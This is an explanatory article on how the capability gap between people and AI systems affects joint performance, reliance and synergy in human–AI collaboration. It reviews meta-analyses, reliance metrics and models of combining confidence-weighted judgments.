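# How the capability gap between people and AI systems affects joint performance, trust, reliance and learning

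## What a capability gap is and how its effects are measured

Many people now work with AI systems. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside an image classifier's output, and a programmer may edit code that a language model drafted. Psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists study this as human–AI collaboration. In most of their experiments, the AI makes a recommendation and the person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems in them.

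A person and an AI system are rarely equally good at a task, and the difference between them is the capability gap. On a growing number of tasks, the gap now favours the AI. One concern is that collaboration fails when the AI is much better than the person. This can mean that the pair does worse than the AI would alone, or that the person does worse than they would have without the AI. An experiment can find one of these failures without the other.

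### The gap, and what an average hides

The capability gap is the AI's performance alone minus the person's performance alone, on the same task and by the same measure. If a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and an AI answers 85, the gap is +15 percentage points. It is negative when the person performs better. The gap is specific to the person, task and measure, so the same AI can outperform a novice but not a specialist. An AI can also be more accurate than a person overall but worse at avoiding the most serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail decisions as cases where rare mistakes have extreme consequences, so a person who catches a few of them may be useful even alongside a more accurate AI.

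Even for a given person, task and measure, the capability gap is a difference between averages, so it doesn't show which cases each side gets wrong. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but they are both wrong on only 5. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either had it would get 20 right, against 12 for the AI alone. If the person had instead missed every case the AI missed, plus two more, the gap would be the same, but picking between their answers could not improve on the AI.

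Hemmer and colleagues also tested this on people. Participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. One group used an ordinary image classifier, and the other used one that the researchers had trained partly on human answers so that it would do well on images people find hard. Both classifiers got 26.7% of the 15 images wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong in both groups, so the gap was about 3 percentage points in each. The joint error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary classifier and 14.6% with the specially trained one. The researchers had picked the images so that the two classifiers would have the same error rate (the specially trained one did worse on the full test set), so the size of the improvement doesn't indicate what a typical system would deliver. But the result does show that two human-AI pairs with the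 same capability gap can have very different joint error rates.

Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences to two sources. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a radiologist has spoken to the patient and the classifier has only the scan, or they may process the same information differently. They may also be better at different parts of a task. In illustration, for example, the person may be better at coming up with an idea for the picture, and the AI may be better at the routine work of filling it in.

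### Joint performance, augmentation and synergy

Joint performance is the quality of the result when the person and the AI work on the task together. Augmentation is joint performance minus the person's performance alone. Synergy is joint performance minus the performance of whichever partner is better alone. Many papers call positive synergy complementarity, or complementary team performance.

Take the person at 70% and the AI at 85%, and suppose that together they reach 80%. Augmentation is +10 points and synergy is −5. The AI has helped the person, and the person has made the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two real cases from an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, in which participants spotted fake hotel reviews or classified pictures of birds:

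| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gap | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 85% | 80% | +15 | +10 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +18 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | −8 | +9 | +9 |

Whenever the AI is the stronger partner, augmentation minus synergy equals the gap, so the two measures can move in opposite directions when the gap changes. Suppose a better model raises the AI's score in the worked example from 85% to 95%, and the joint score rises from 80% to 88%. Augmentation increases from +10 to +18 and synergy decreases from −5 to −7. Researchers could correctly report from the same data that collaboration improved or that it got worse, depending on which measure they used.

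The vocabulary is not quite settled. In their 2024 formal definitions, Vaccaro and colleagues reserved "negative synergy" for a pair that does worse than either partner would alone, a much worse outcome than the −5 in the example. Here a negative value means only that the pair did worse than the better partner would alone.

### The three-condition experiment

Measuring both quantities requires testing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. Many studies don't test the AI alone. If people's scores in such a study rise from 70% to 80% with the AI's help, the AI alone might score 75% (a synergy of +5 points) or 95% (a synergy of −15 points). Adding more participants would not show which is correct.

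Experiments often don't measure how the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of experiments on generative AI that is kept up to date by AI agents, collected 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments. Only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The other nine in ten effect sizes can show whether the AI helped the person, but not whether the person helped the AI. The 54 experiments may also be unusual in other ways, as the researchers caution, so their results on synergy may not apply to the rest.

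Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to look at augmentation alone, because the relevant comparison is with the person unaided. Another reason is that a language model's performance without a user is hard to measure. A researcher can run an image classifier over the test images, but somebody has to write the prompt for a chatbot, and a model that receives the full text of a case may do much better than the same model in conversation with a user who leaves half of it out. The AI-alone result therefore depends on choices that the researcher should report, such as the prompt and how much of the case the model receives.

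Experiments score performance in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes or dollars of error. To pool the results, reviewers convert each one to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If pairs average 80%, people alone average 70%, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, g is about 0.5. With 20 people in each group, the correction lowers g to 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For measures where less is better, such as time, reviewers flip the sign so that a positive g always means better performance.

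The same formula applies to augmentation and synergy, with a different baseline for each. Although g puts results in a common unit, it depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how much the AI helped. The same 10 points would give a g of about 1.0 if the standard deviation were 10, so readers can't convert a pooled g back into percentage points without knowing the standard deviation.

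### Ways of varying the gap

To find out what a gap does, researchers have to change it, and each way of changing it brings something else along.

Researchers can keep the AI fixed and recruit people of different skill. This is close to how gaps arise at work, where a trainee and a consultant may use the same software. However, researchers can't assign expertise at random, and specialists also tend to differ from novices in confidence and in what they have at stake, either of which could produce the result. Sorting participants by a pre-test adds another problem, because people who scored badly partly by bad luck will improve on the next round whatever the AI does. Much of the literature barely varies skill. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices.

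Researchers can instead keep the participants comparable and randomly assign them to a weaker or a stronger model. This gives good causal evidence about the overall effect of using one model rather than the other. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the capability gap, because a stronger language model may also write longer or more persuasive answers and make different kinds of mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues' two classifiers were equally accurate but had very different effects, so researchers should be careful about attributing a difference between two models to accuracy.

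Researchers can vary an AI's accuracy while keeping its wording and interface the same by simulating the AI. In this "Wizard of Oz" design, they write the advice themselves and, for example, make 17 of 20 recommendations correct to present an 85% accurate system. But they also have to invent the errors. A participant who sees the AI fail on an obvious case will probably draw a different lesson from one who sees it fail on a hard case, and the results then depend on where the researchers put the mistakes. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used simulated AI. Vaccaro and colleagues included such designs in their 2024 analysis (65 of 370 effect sizes) but excluded them from their 2026 one.

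Games allow very wide capability gaps because ratings such as those used in chess have no upper limit, whereas a person who scores 90% on a test can face a gap of at most 10 percentage points. A difference in chess ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, which is about 0.76 points per game for a 200-point difference and about 0.91 for a 400-point difference. Chess engines exist at every level from beginner to far beyond the best humans. Researchers can also use a weak engine in place of the person, which lets them run thousands of games. But engines don't trust their partners or get bored, so games between engines can test only how well a strong player's moves fit with a weak partner's.

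Finally, the task can change while the AI's accuracy stays the same, as in the review and bird tasks above. The AI scored 73% on both, but the gap went from +18 on reviews to −8 on birds because people were more accurate on birds. Any difference in the outcome could then come from the gap or from some other difference between the tasks.

### Trust, reliance and override

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, specifically how far a person's final answer or action follows the AI's. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they trusted and intended to believe the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The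 ratings therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which makes a trust questionnaire a poor substitute for observing behaviour directly.

Most researchers measure reliance by having participants answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this design. The first answer makes finer measures of reliance possible, but it also makes the situation somewhat artificial, because outside the laboratory people often see the AI's answer before they have formed their own.

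The worked example can be filled in to show how the measures differ. Suppose the 100 questions have two possible answers each, so that two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer:

| First answers | Questions | What the person does after the advice | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | Switches on 16, stays on 9 | 16 |
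| Only the person right | 10 | Switches on 6, stays on 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 87 of 100, or 87%. It overstates reliance because in 65 of those 87 matches the person had chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's advice. The switching rate is a better measure because it covers only the 35 cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The person switched to the AI's answer in 22 of them, or 63%. However, this rate still counts good and bad switches alike.

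Separate rates for right and wrong advice deal with that problem. The person accepted right advice in 16 of 25 disagreements (64%) and wrong advice in 6 of 10 (60%), so they barely distinguished between the two. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas for relative AI reliance, the share of disagreements with right advice in which the person accepted it (64%), and relative self-reliance, the share with wrong advice in which the person rejected it (4 of 10, or 40%). Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An older convention also counts the 5 shared errors as over-reliance, giving a rate of 11 in 15 (73%). Raees and Papangelis found 10 studies that used the older convention and 10 that used the relative rates, so over-reliance figures from different papers may not be comparable.

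An override occurs when a person replaces the AI's answer with their own. In the example, 4 of the 13 overrides corrected the AI and 9 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The difference, −5, is the synergy. Similarly, the 16 good switches minus the 6 bad ones give the augmentation of +10. So when the AI is stronger and the person's final answer is either their own first answer or the AI's, synergy is positive only if good overrides outnumber bad ones.

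Changing how an AI presents its advice can move the rates at which people accept right advice and reject wrong advice in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included similar examples accepted right advice more often than those who saw which features had driven the AI's answer, but rejected wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the researchers warn against taking the overall gain as evidence that participants got better at spotting errors.

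For numerical estimates, the standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone values a house at $400,000, the AI suggests $500,000, and the person settles on $460,000, the weight is 0.6. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counted any positive weight as reliance. The weight doesn't measure whether the person was right to move that far. If the house were actually worth $420,000, the best weight would have been 0.2.

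*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that these measures do not separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The paper defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person, and compares this with what an ideally rational decision-maker would do with the same information. Suppose the information in the example was enough to resolve every disagreement correctly. The ideal person would switch on 25 of the 35 and score 95%. If limited to 22 switches, as many as the actual person made, they would score 92%. The actual person scored 15 points below the ideal, losing 3 points by switching too rarely and 12 by switching on the wrong questions. By the paper's definition, this person under-relies on the AI, even though they accepted most of the wrong advice they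 could have rejected.

The ideal score depends heavily on that assumption. If nothing in the question or the advice helps tell good recommendations from bad ones, the best policy is to always follow the stronger partner, which here gives 85% and a synergy of zero.

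## What pooled experiments show when the AI is stronger or weaker

Vaccaro and colleagues have pooled experiments on human–AI collaboration twice, in 2024 and in 2026. For the 2024 review, they kept 74 of the 5,126 papers their initial search returned, mainly because these reported how the person, the AI and the pair each performed. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (synergy, g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

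Both averages mix two situations, and the results look very different once they are separated:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

People gained more from working with an AI that was stronger than they were, but the pair did much worse than the AI alone. When the person was stronger, the pair did better than either did alone.

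The two figures in the second row should be identical, because the person is the better partner there. They probably differ because the statistical model uses all 370 effect sizes to estimate how much results vary. That variation is larger for synergy than for augmentation, so the model weights the same 121 results differently in the two columns. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the 121 results separately and got +0.39 for both (0.20 to 0.58), which is the safer figure to use. The AI-stronger results barely change when analysed separately (+0.73 and −0.53).

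### A second review, run by AI agents

The 2026 review covers only generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so its experiments hardly overlap with the earlier ones. They also no longer required papers to report how the AI performed on its own.

The researchers set the rules in advance, and AI agents did most of the reading. In June 2026 the researchers collected 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed the citations to and from every paper that qualified, including those it found this way. By 26 October 2026 this process had produced 15,495 records. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, built on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from them.

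Humans checked very little of this. After the initial search, the researchers did what they call a sanity check on 30 papers at each of three stages (screening abstracts, reviewing full texts and extracting numbers). An auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 examined another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and the full-text disagreements were over papers it couldn't open. It found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size, but errors in up to about 10% of papers could still go unnoticed in a sample of 30. Wrongly rejected papers could be a bigger problem. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records, and if 1% of those were eligible, the review would be missing about 130 papers.

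The averages are close to the earlier ones. Augmentation was g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) across all 1,955 effect sizes. Synergy was g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) across the 171 that included a measurement of the AI alone. Eight of the 54 experiments behind the synergy estimate were outliers, and without them it is −0.20. So the change from the earlier −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that collaboration has got worse with newer AI. The confidence intervals also overlap, and the two reviews used different rules for including papers.

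### When the person is stronger

The reviews disagree about what happens when the person is the better partner. In that case, augmentation and synergy are the same quantity. Vaccaro and colleagues found a gain of about 0.39 in 2024. In 2026, they found that pairs outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

The second review doesn't confirm the earlier gain, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Its reported test (p = 0.007) shows only that augmentation differs between the two situations, which was also true in 2024. The comparison can use only the experiments that measured the AI alone, which leaves few on each side.

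In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. The bird pictures in Cabrera, Perer and Hong's experiment fit this idea, since people were more accurate than the AI on them and the two together did better than either alone. But Cabrera, Perer and Hong didn't manipulate how well people could judge the AI's advice, so this explanation for the pair's success is a hypothesis. The explanation should also apply to generative AI, so the absence of a clear gain in the 2026 review counts somewhat against it. However, the two reviews also differed in the types of AI and the tasks they covered, and either could explain the difference in results.

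### A simple averaging model

Much of the pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that on each question the person submits their own answer with probability w and the AI's answer otherwise, without any ability to tell which is right. The pair's expected score is then a weighted average:

joint performance = w × person's score + (1 − w) × AI's score

Subtracting the person's score gives an augmentation of (1 − w) times the gap. If the AI is stronger, subtracting its score gives a synergy of −w times the gap. For example, if the person scores 60, the AI scores 90 and w is 0.3, the pair scores 18 + 63 = 81. The person has gained 21 points and the pair is 9 points below the AI. The table keeps the person's score at 60 and w at 0.3, and changes only the AI:

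| AI alone | Gap | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | 46 | −14 | −14 |
| 70 | +10 | 67 | +7 | −3 |
| 90 | +30 | 81 | +21 | −9 |
| 100 | +40 | 88 | +28 | −12 |

As the AI improves from 70 to 100, the person gains more and the pair falls further behind the AI, even though the person's behavior does not change. A growing loss relative to the AI is therefore not enough to show that people collaborate worse with better systems. When the AI is stronger than the person, collaboration in this model "breaks down" in only one of the two senses. The pair always does worse than the AI alone (unless w is zero), but the person never does worse than they would have without it.

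The averaging model also makes augmentation less impressive. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, a referee worried that most of the benefit might come from a stronger AI improving a weaker person's performance, and pointed out that the same is technically true of Google or Word. In the averaging model, all of the benefit comes this way, and augmentation can be very large even though the person contributes nothing that the AI lacks.

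The pooled results give a rough estimate of w. An augmentation of 0.74 and a synergy of −0.54 imply a gap of about 1.28 standard deviations between people and the AI, and the pair scored 0.54 below the AI alone. That makes w about 0.42, as if people had kept their own answers on two questions in five. Individual experiments vary a lot, and the one on fake hotel reviews gives a w of 0.22. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which physicians had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. That gives a w of 0.89, so the physicians' scores hardly reflected the model's advantage.

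Any joint score between the two partners' scores corresponds to some w, so calculating a w is not evidence that people really behave this way. The model is easier to test when the person is stronger, because it then predicts a loss. The person replaces some of their answers with answers that are worse on average, as in the first row of the table. No value of w can produce a gain because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, a simple average of the two partners could never produce synergy. The 2024 results therefore can't come from averaging alone. People in those experiments must have been following the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, or combining answers in some other useful way. The 2026 results are easier to reconcile with averaging, but even a joint score equal to the person's own would be better than the model predicts.

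The model describes average scores. If one person's estimate of a house price is too high and another's is too low, the average of their estimates can be closer to the truth than either estimate, but the average of their scores can't be better than the better person's score.

### Task type, feedback and other moderators

In the 2024 review, synergy also differed by type of task. It was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) on creation tasks, which called for open-ended work such as writing. The difference was statistically significant, but the creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero.

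It would be natural to conclude that people and AI collaborate better on creative work. But the two kinds of task also differed in who was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues reported how the pair compared with each partner separately, and subtracting one result from the other gives an approximate capability gap. The table does this for several of their subgroups:

| Subgroup | Pair vs person (g) | Pair vs AI (g) | Approximate gap | Synergy (g) |
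|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation tasks | +0.52 | +1.07 | −0.55 | +0.19 |
| Decision tasks | +0.65 | +0.22 | +0.43 | −0.27 |
| Deep learning models | +0.60 | +0.61 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Simpler ("shallow") models | +0.58 | −0.32 | +0.90 | −0.59 |
| Published in 2020 | +0.64 | −0.21 | +0.85 | −0.56 |
| Published in 2023 | +0.81 | +0.67 | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Numeric data | +0.84 | −1.05 | +1.89 | −1.08 |
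| Text data | +0.41 | +0.63 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

These gaps are rough because each pooled average weights the experiments differently. Synergy is generally lower where the AI was further ahead, with text data as the main exception. On creation tasks, people were ahead of the AI by about half a standard deviation, so the advantage of these tasks could come from the nature of the work or from the weakness of AI at open-ended work before mid-2023. The AI's lead over the participants shrank between 2020 and 2023. That would be enough to reduce the loss over those years even if nobody had become better at collaborating, although Vaccaro and colleagues saw the improvement as a possible sign of progress.

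In the 2026 review, people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks, but the AI was clearly better on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found the larger benefits of a stronger AI mainly on decision tasks. This again makes it hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the capability gap.

Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy in the 2024 review, but were associated with higher augmentation in the 2026 review (p = 0.002). Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, benefited less than other participants in the 2026 review, whereas the 2024 review found no significant difference. Setting a division of labour in advance was associated with better results in the 2026 review, but the 2024 review had only four effect sizes from such designs.

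Results on explanations may be inconsistent because the value of explanations depends on whether people can learn from them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its output. Synergy was then −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it.

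This result is plausible, because participants who never find out which answers were right have little chance of learning when to trust the AI. But it is also fragile. The +0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original moderators included alongside feedback, and the direction stayed the same every time. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Until those are run, it remains possible that the average loss partly reflects how researchers tend to design their studies.

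### How far to trust the averages

Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 review, 97.7% of the variation in synergy went beyond what sampling error would produce. The underlying effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the size of the average loss. Among the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive. Even where the AI was stronger, the standard deviation was about 1.1 around an average of −0.53, so if the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them would be gains. A manager who knows only that an AI outperforms the staff can expect the combination to do worse than the AI alone on average, but can't predict the result of a particular combination with much confidence.

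Vaccaro and colleagues also did not register whether the human or the AI was better alone as a moderator before the 2024 analysis. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in synergy between the two groups (F = 81.79, p < 0.001). But researchers did not assign experiments to the groups, which also differ in task, data and type of AI. The 2026 review describes all its moderator results as exploratory and does not correct for multiple comparisons.

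Measurement error also biases synergy estimates downward, because synergy is calculated against the higher of two measured averages. Suppose that a person and an AI would both score 70% in the long run, and that an experiment measures each with a standard error of 4.5 points (as with 20 participants and a standard deviation of 20). The higher of the two measured scores will average about 72.5%. A pair that truly scores 70% will then appear to have a synergy of −2.5 points, or about −0.13 in units of g, which is large compared with the average synergy of −0.23. But this bias matters only when the partners' abilities are close. With a true gap of 15 points, the better partner almost always scores higher, and the bias falls to about 0.02 points. Measurement error therefore can't explain much of the −0.54 in experiments where the AI was much stronger.

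Noise also exaggerates the link between the gap and augmentation. If people working alone score low by chance, both the AI's measured lead and the apparent benefit of working with it grow. If they score high by chance, the measured benefit shrinks and the experiment is more likely to count as one where the person is stronger. The 2024 gain in experiments where the person was stronger is therefore more impressive, because this bias tends to shrink it.

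However, selective publication may inflate that gain. In both reviews, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, as would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Neither review found clear evidence of the same problem for synergy. But augmentation and synergy are identical when the person is stronger than the AI, so the +0.39 could be inflated even though the overall synergy figure looks sound.

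Both reviews left out preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. This excludes some weak studies, but new models come out faster than papers get through peer review, so the results lean toward older AI. Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about the 2024 review, whose experiments mostly used simple classifier-style systems. Some of the excluded work found the opposite of the average result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a preprint, a standard ordering algorithm passed its recommendation to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then to a person. The last arrangement scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the other two. This gain of about 10% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), and choosing the better baseline would have biased the estimated gain downward. People in the "human-only" condition also had the algorithm's recommendation,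 so the experiment measures what the combination adds for people who already had some computer support.

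## When a weaker judge can still improve a stronger one

In the averaging model, a person who can't tell whose answer is right only makes the stronger partner's answers worse. To beat the stronger partner, a pair needs a way to tell, in each case, whose answer to use. Confidence is an obvious candidate, and some of the clearest evidence on how well it works comes from pairs of people.

### Two people who share their confidence

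In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person chose the display they thought it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers then estimated the sensitivity of each person and of the pair. Sensitivity is higher when a person or pair can answer reliably with a smaller difference in contrast.

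They compared four models of how a pair might decide. In the formulas, s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities:

| How the pair decides | Pair's sensitivity | Partners at 1.0 and 0.8 | Partners at 1.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Learn who is better and follow that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
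| Share their evidence and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

In the confidence-sharing model, each person reports how strong their evidence seems relative to the noise in their own perception, and the pair follows the more confident person when they disagree. This gives the same answer as adding the two reports. The scaling makes both reports equally noisy, so a weak partner adds as much noise as a strong one but less signal. The sum has a signal of s₁ + s₂ and √2 times the noise of a single report, which gives the formula in the table. The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

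If the stronger person judges a contrast difference correctly 84% of the time, a partner with 41% of their sensitivity would be right about 66% of the time. A partner with 30% would be right 62% of the time and would lower the pair's accuracy to 82%.

The formula in the last row describes ideal weighting, in which the pair multiplies each person's confidence by that person's sensitivity before adding the two. A very weak partner would then have very little influence. If the two people's errors are independent, the result can't be worse than the stronger person's alone. Treating both people's confidence as equally informative lowers the result from 1.04 to 0.92.

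In the first experiment, the members of each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivities, and the pairs did clearly better than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both people's displays on some trials. The 11 pairs still benefited when both people had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one had it. When the weaker person had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than its better member. The confidence-sharing model fitted the results well, while ideal weighting predicted better performance than the unequal pairs achieved.

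Two more experiments tested whether the pairs needed to talk or to get feedback. Pairs who could share only their choices, but learned after each trial who had been right, did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still benefited from working together. The benefit on this task therefore came from talking, which fits the idea that pairs succeed by comparing how confident they are.

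Confidence can also mislead. An experiment quoted in MindBlog's *further work on when two head are* (2012) paired people who never met and used the more confident person's answer. This worked on questions that most people got right, but did worse than the better individual on those most people got wrong, because confidence tracked what most people believed rather than what was true. The 41% limit is specific to pairs of people on one visual task, and Bahrami and colleagues left open whether it applies elsewhere. A person and an AI may express confidence on very different scales, so there is no reason to expect the same limit for them.

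### Weighting a person and an AI by formula

A formula can give each partner's confidence its own weight, estimated from past cases with known answers, rather than treating everyone's confidence as equally informative. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Each test item paired a real abstract from a neuroscience journal with a version altered to report different results, and the task was to pick the real one. The experts rated their own confidence. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much better it predicted the text of one version than the other.

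The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. The researchers combined team members' answers using logistic regression, with one fitted weight per member, and tested this method on items they had not used for fitting. Adding a human improved all seven possible model-only teams, from each single model to all three together.

So a weaker judge can improve a stronger one even when the stronger one is an AI. But the researchers chose models that were not far ahead of the experts, because they expected a "vastly superior teammate" to leave little for people to add. Current models are much stronger than Llama 2, so the result is weak evidence of how much an expert would add to one of them. The experts also never saw the models' answers. The study measures how much useful information their judgements contained, and a person making the final decision may not use that information as well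 as a fitted formula does.

When a formula combines two judgments, a much weaker judge is more likely to help if the two make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this with 4,800 distorted photographs, 145 participants and five image classifiers, which they trained to different degrees to vary their accuracy. They estimated the correlation between two judges' confidence in the possible labels, after accounting for the correct label. It was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, and only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier.

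Their formula for combining two equally noisy judges also shows what correlation does to a pair. If the weaker judge has a fraction k of the stronger one's sensitivity and their correlation is ρ, ideal weighting multiplies the stronger judge's sensitivity by

√(1 + (k − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²))

For the partners at 1.0 and 0.8, the formula gives 1.28 with no correlation (as in the earlier table), 1.09 with a correlation of 0.4, and only 1.01 with a correlation of 0.7. If k equals ρ, the weaker judge adds nothing. If k is below ρ, the formula gives the weaker judge a negative weight and uses their answers to cancel errors that both judges share. This could help a computer program, but it is hard to imagine a person using their own opinion that way.

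Steyvers and colleagues found that combining a person with a classifier succeeded only when the two were fairly close in accuracy. To succeed by their definition, the combination had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, which is harder than beating the better partner alone. With the correlations they used for their predictions, the formula implies that a person needs about 72% of a classifier's sensitivity to be a better addition to it than a second, equally good classifier. If the person's errors were unrelated to the classifiers', about 41% would be enough. (The match with the limit for two people is a coincidence.) The narrow range therefore matters most to someone choosing between adding a person and adding another AI. Someone with no second AI to add can benefit from a weaker person.

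On the most distorted images, combining only the labels that the person and the classifier chose gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding their confidence and a correction for their typical mistakes raised accuracy to 74.8%.

### Where each partner is better

A person and an AI can differ in what they know, which Hemmer and colleagues call information asymmetry, or in how they process it, which they call capability asymmetry. The low correlation in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is an example of capability asymmetry, since people and classifiers saw the same photographs. Hemmer and colleagues also tested information asymmetry by having people estimate house prices with help from an AI that had only a table of data about each house, while the people also saw a photograph. People and the AI did better together than either did alone.

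They also distinguish two ways a pair can gain. The pair can use the more accurate partner's answer on each case, or it can produce an answer better than either partner's, for example by averaging an estimate that is too high with one that is too low.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, consider only the first kind of gain. They divide cases into types and assume that on each type the pair's average error lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's. How close it is to the person's depends on the weight that the person gives their own judgement. In their three examples, half the cases are of type A and half are of type B, and lower numbers are better:

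| Example | Type of case | Person alone | AI alone | Weight on person | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 2 | A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 3 | A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

In all three examples, the person's average error is 0.75, the AI's is 0.50, and the person gives their own judgement an average weight of one half. In the first, the person trusts themselves on the cases where the AI is better, and the pair's average error is 0.79, worse than either partner's alone. In the second, the person mostly trusts whichever partner is better on each case, and the pair's error is 0.53, still slightly worse than the AI's. The third uses the same weights as the second, but the pair does better than the AI, with an error of 0.45, only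 because the two partners' strengths differ more.

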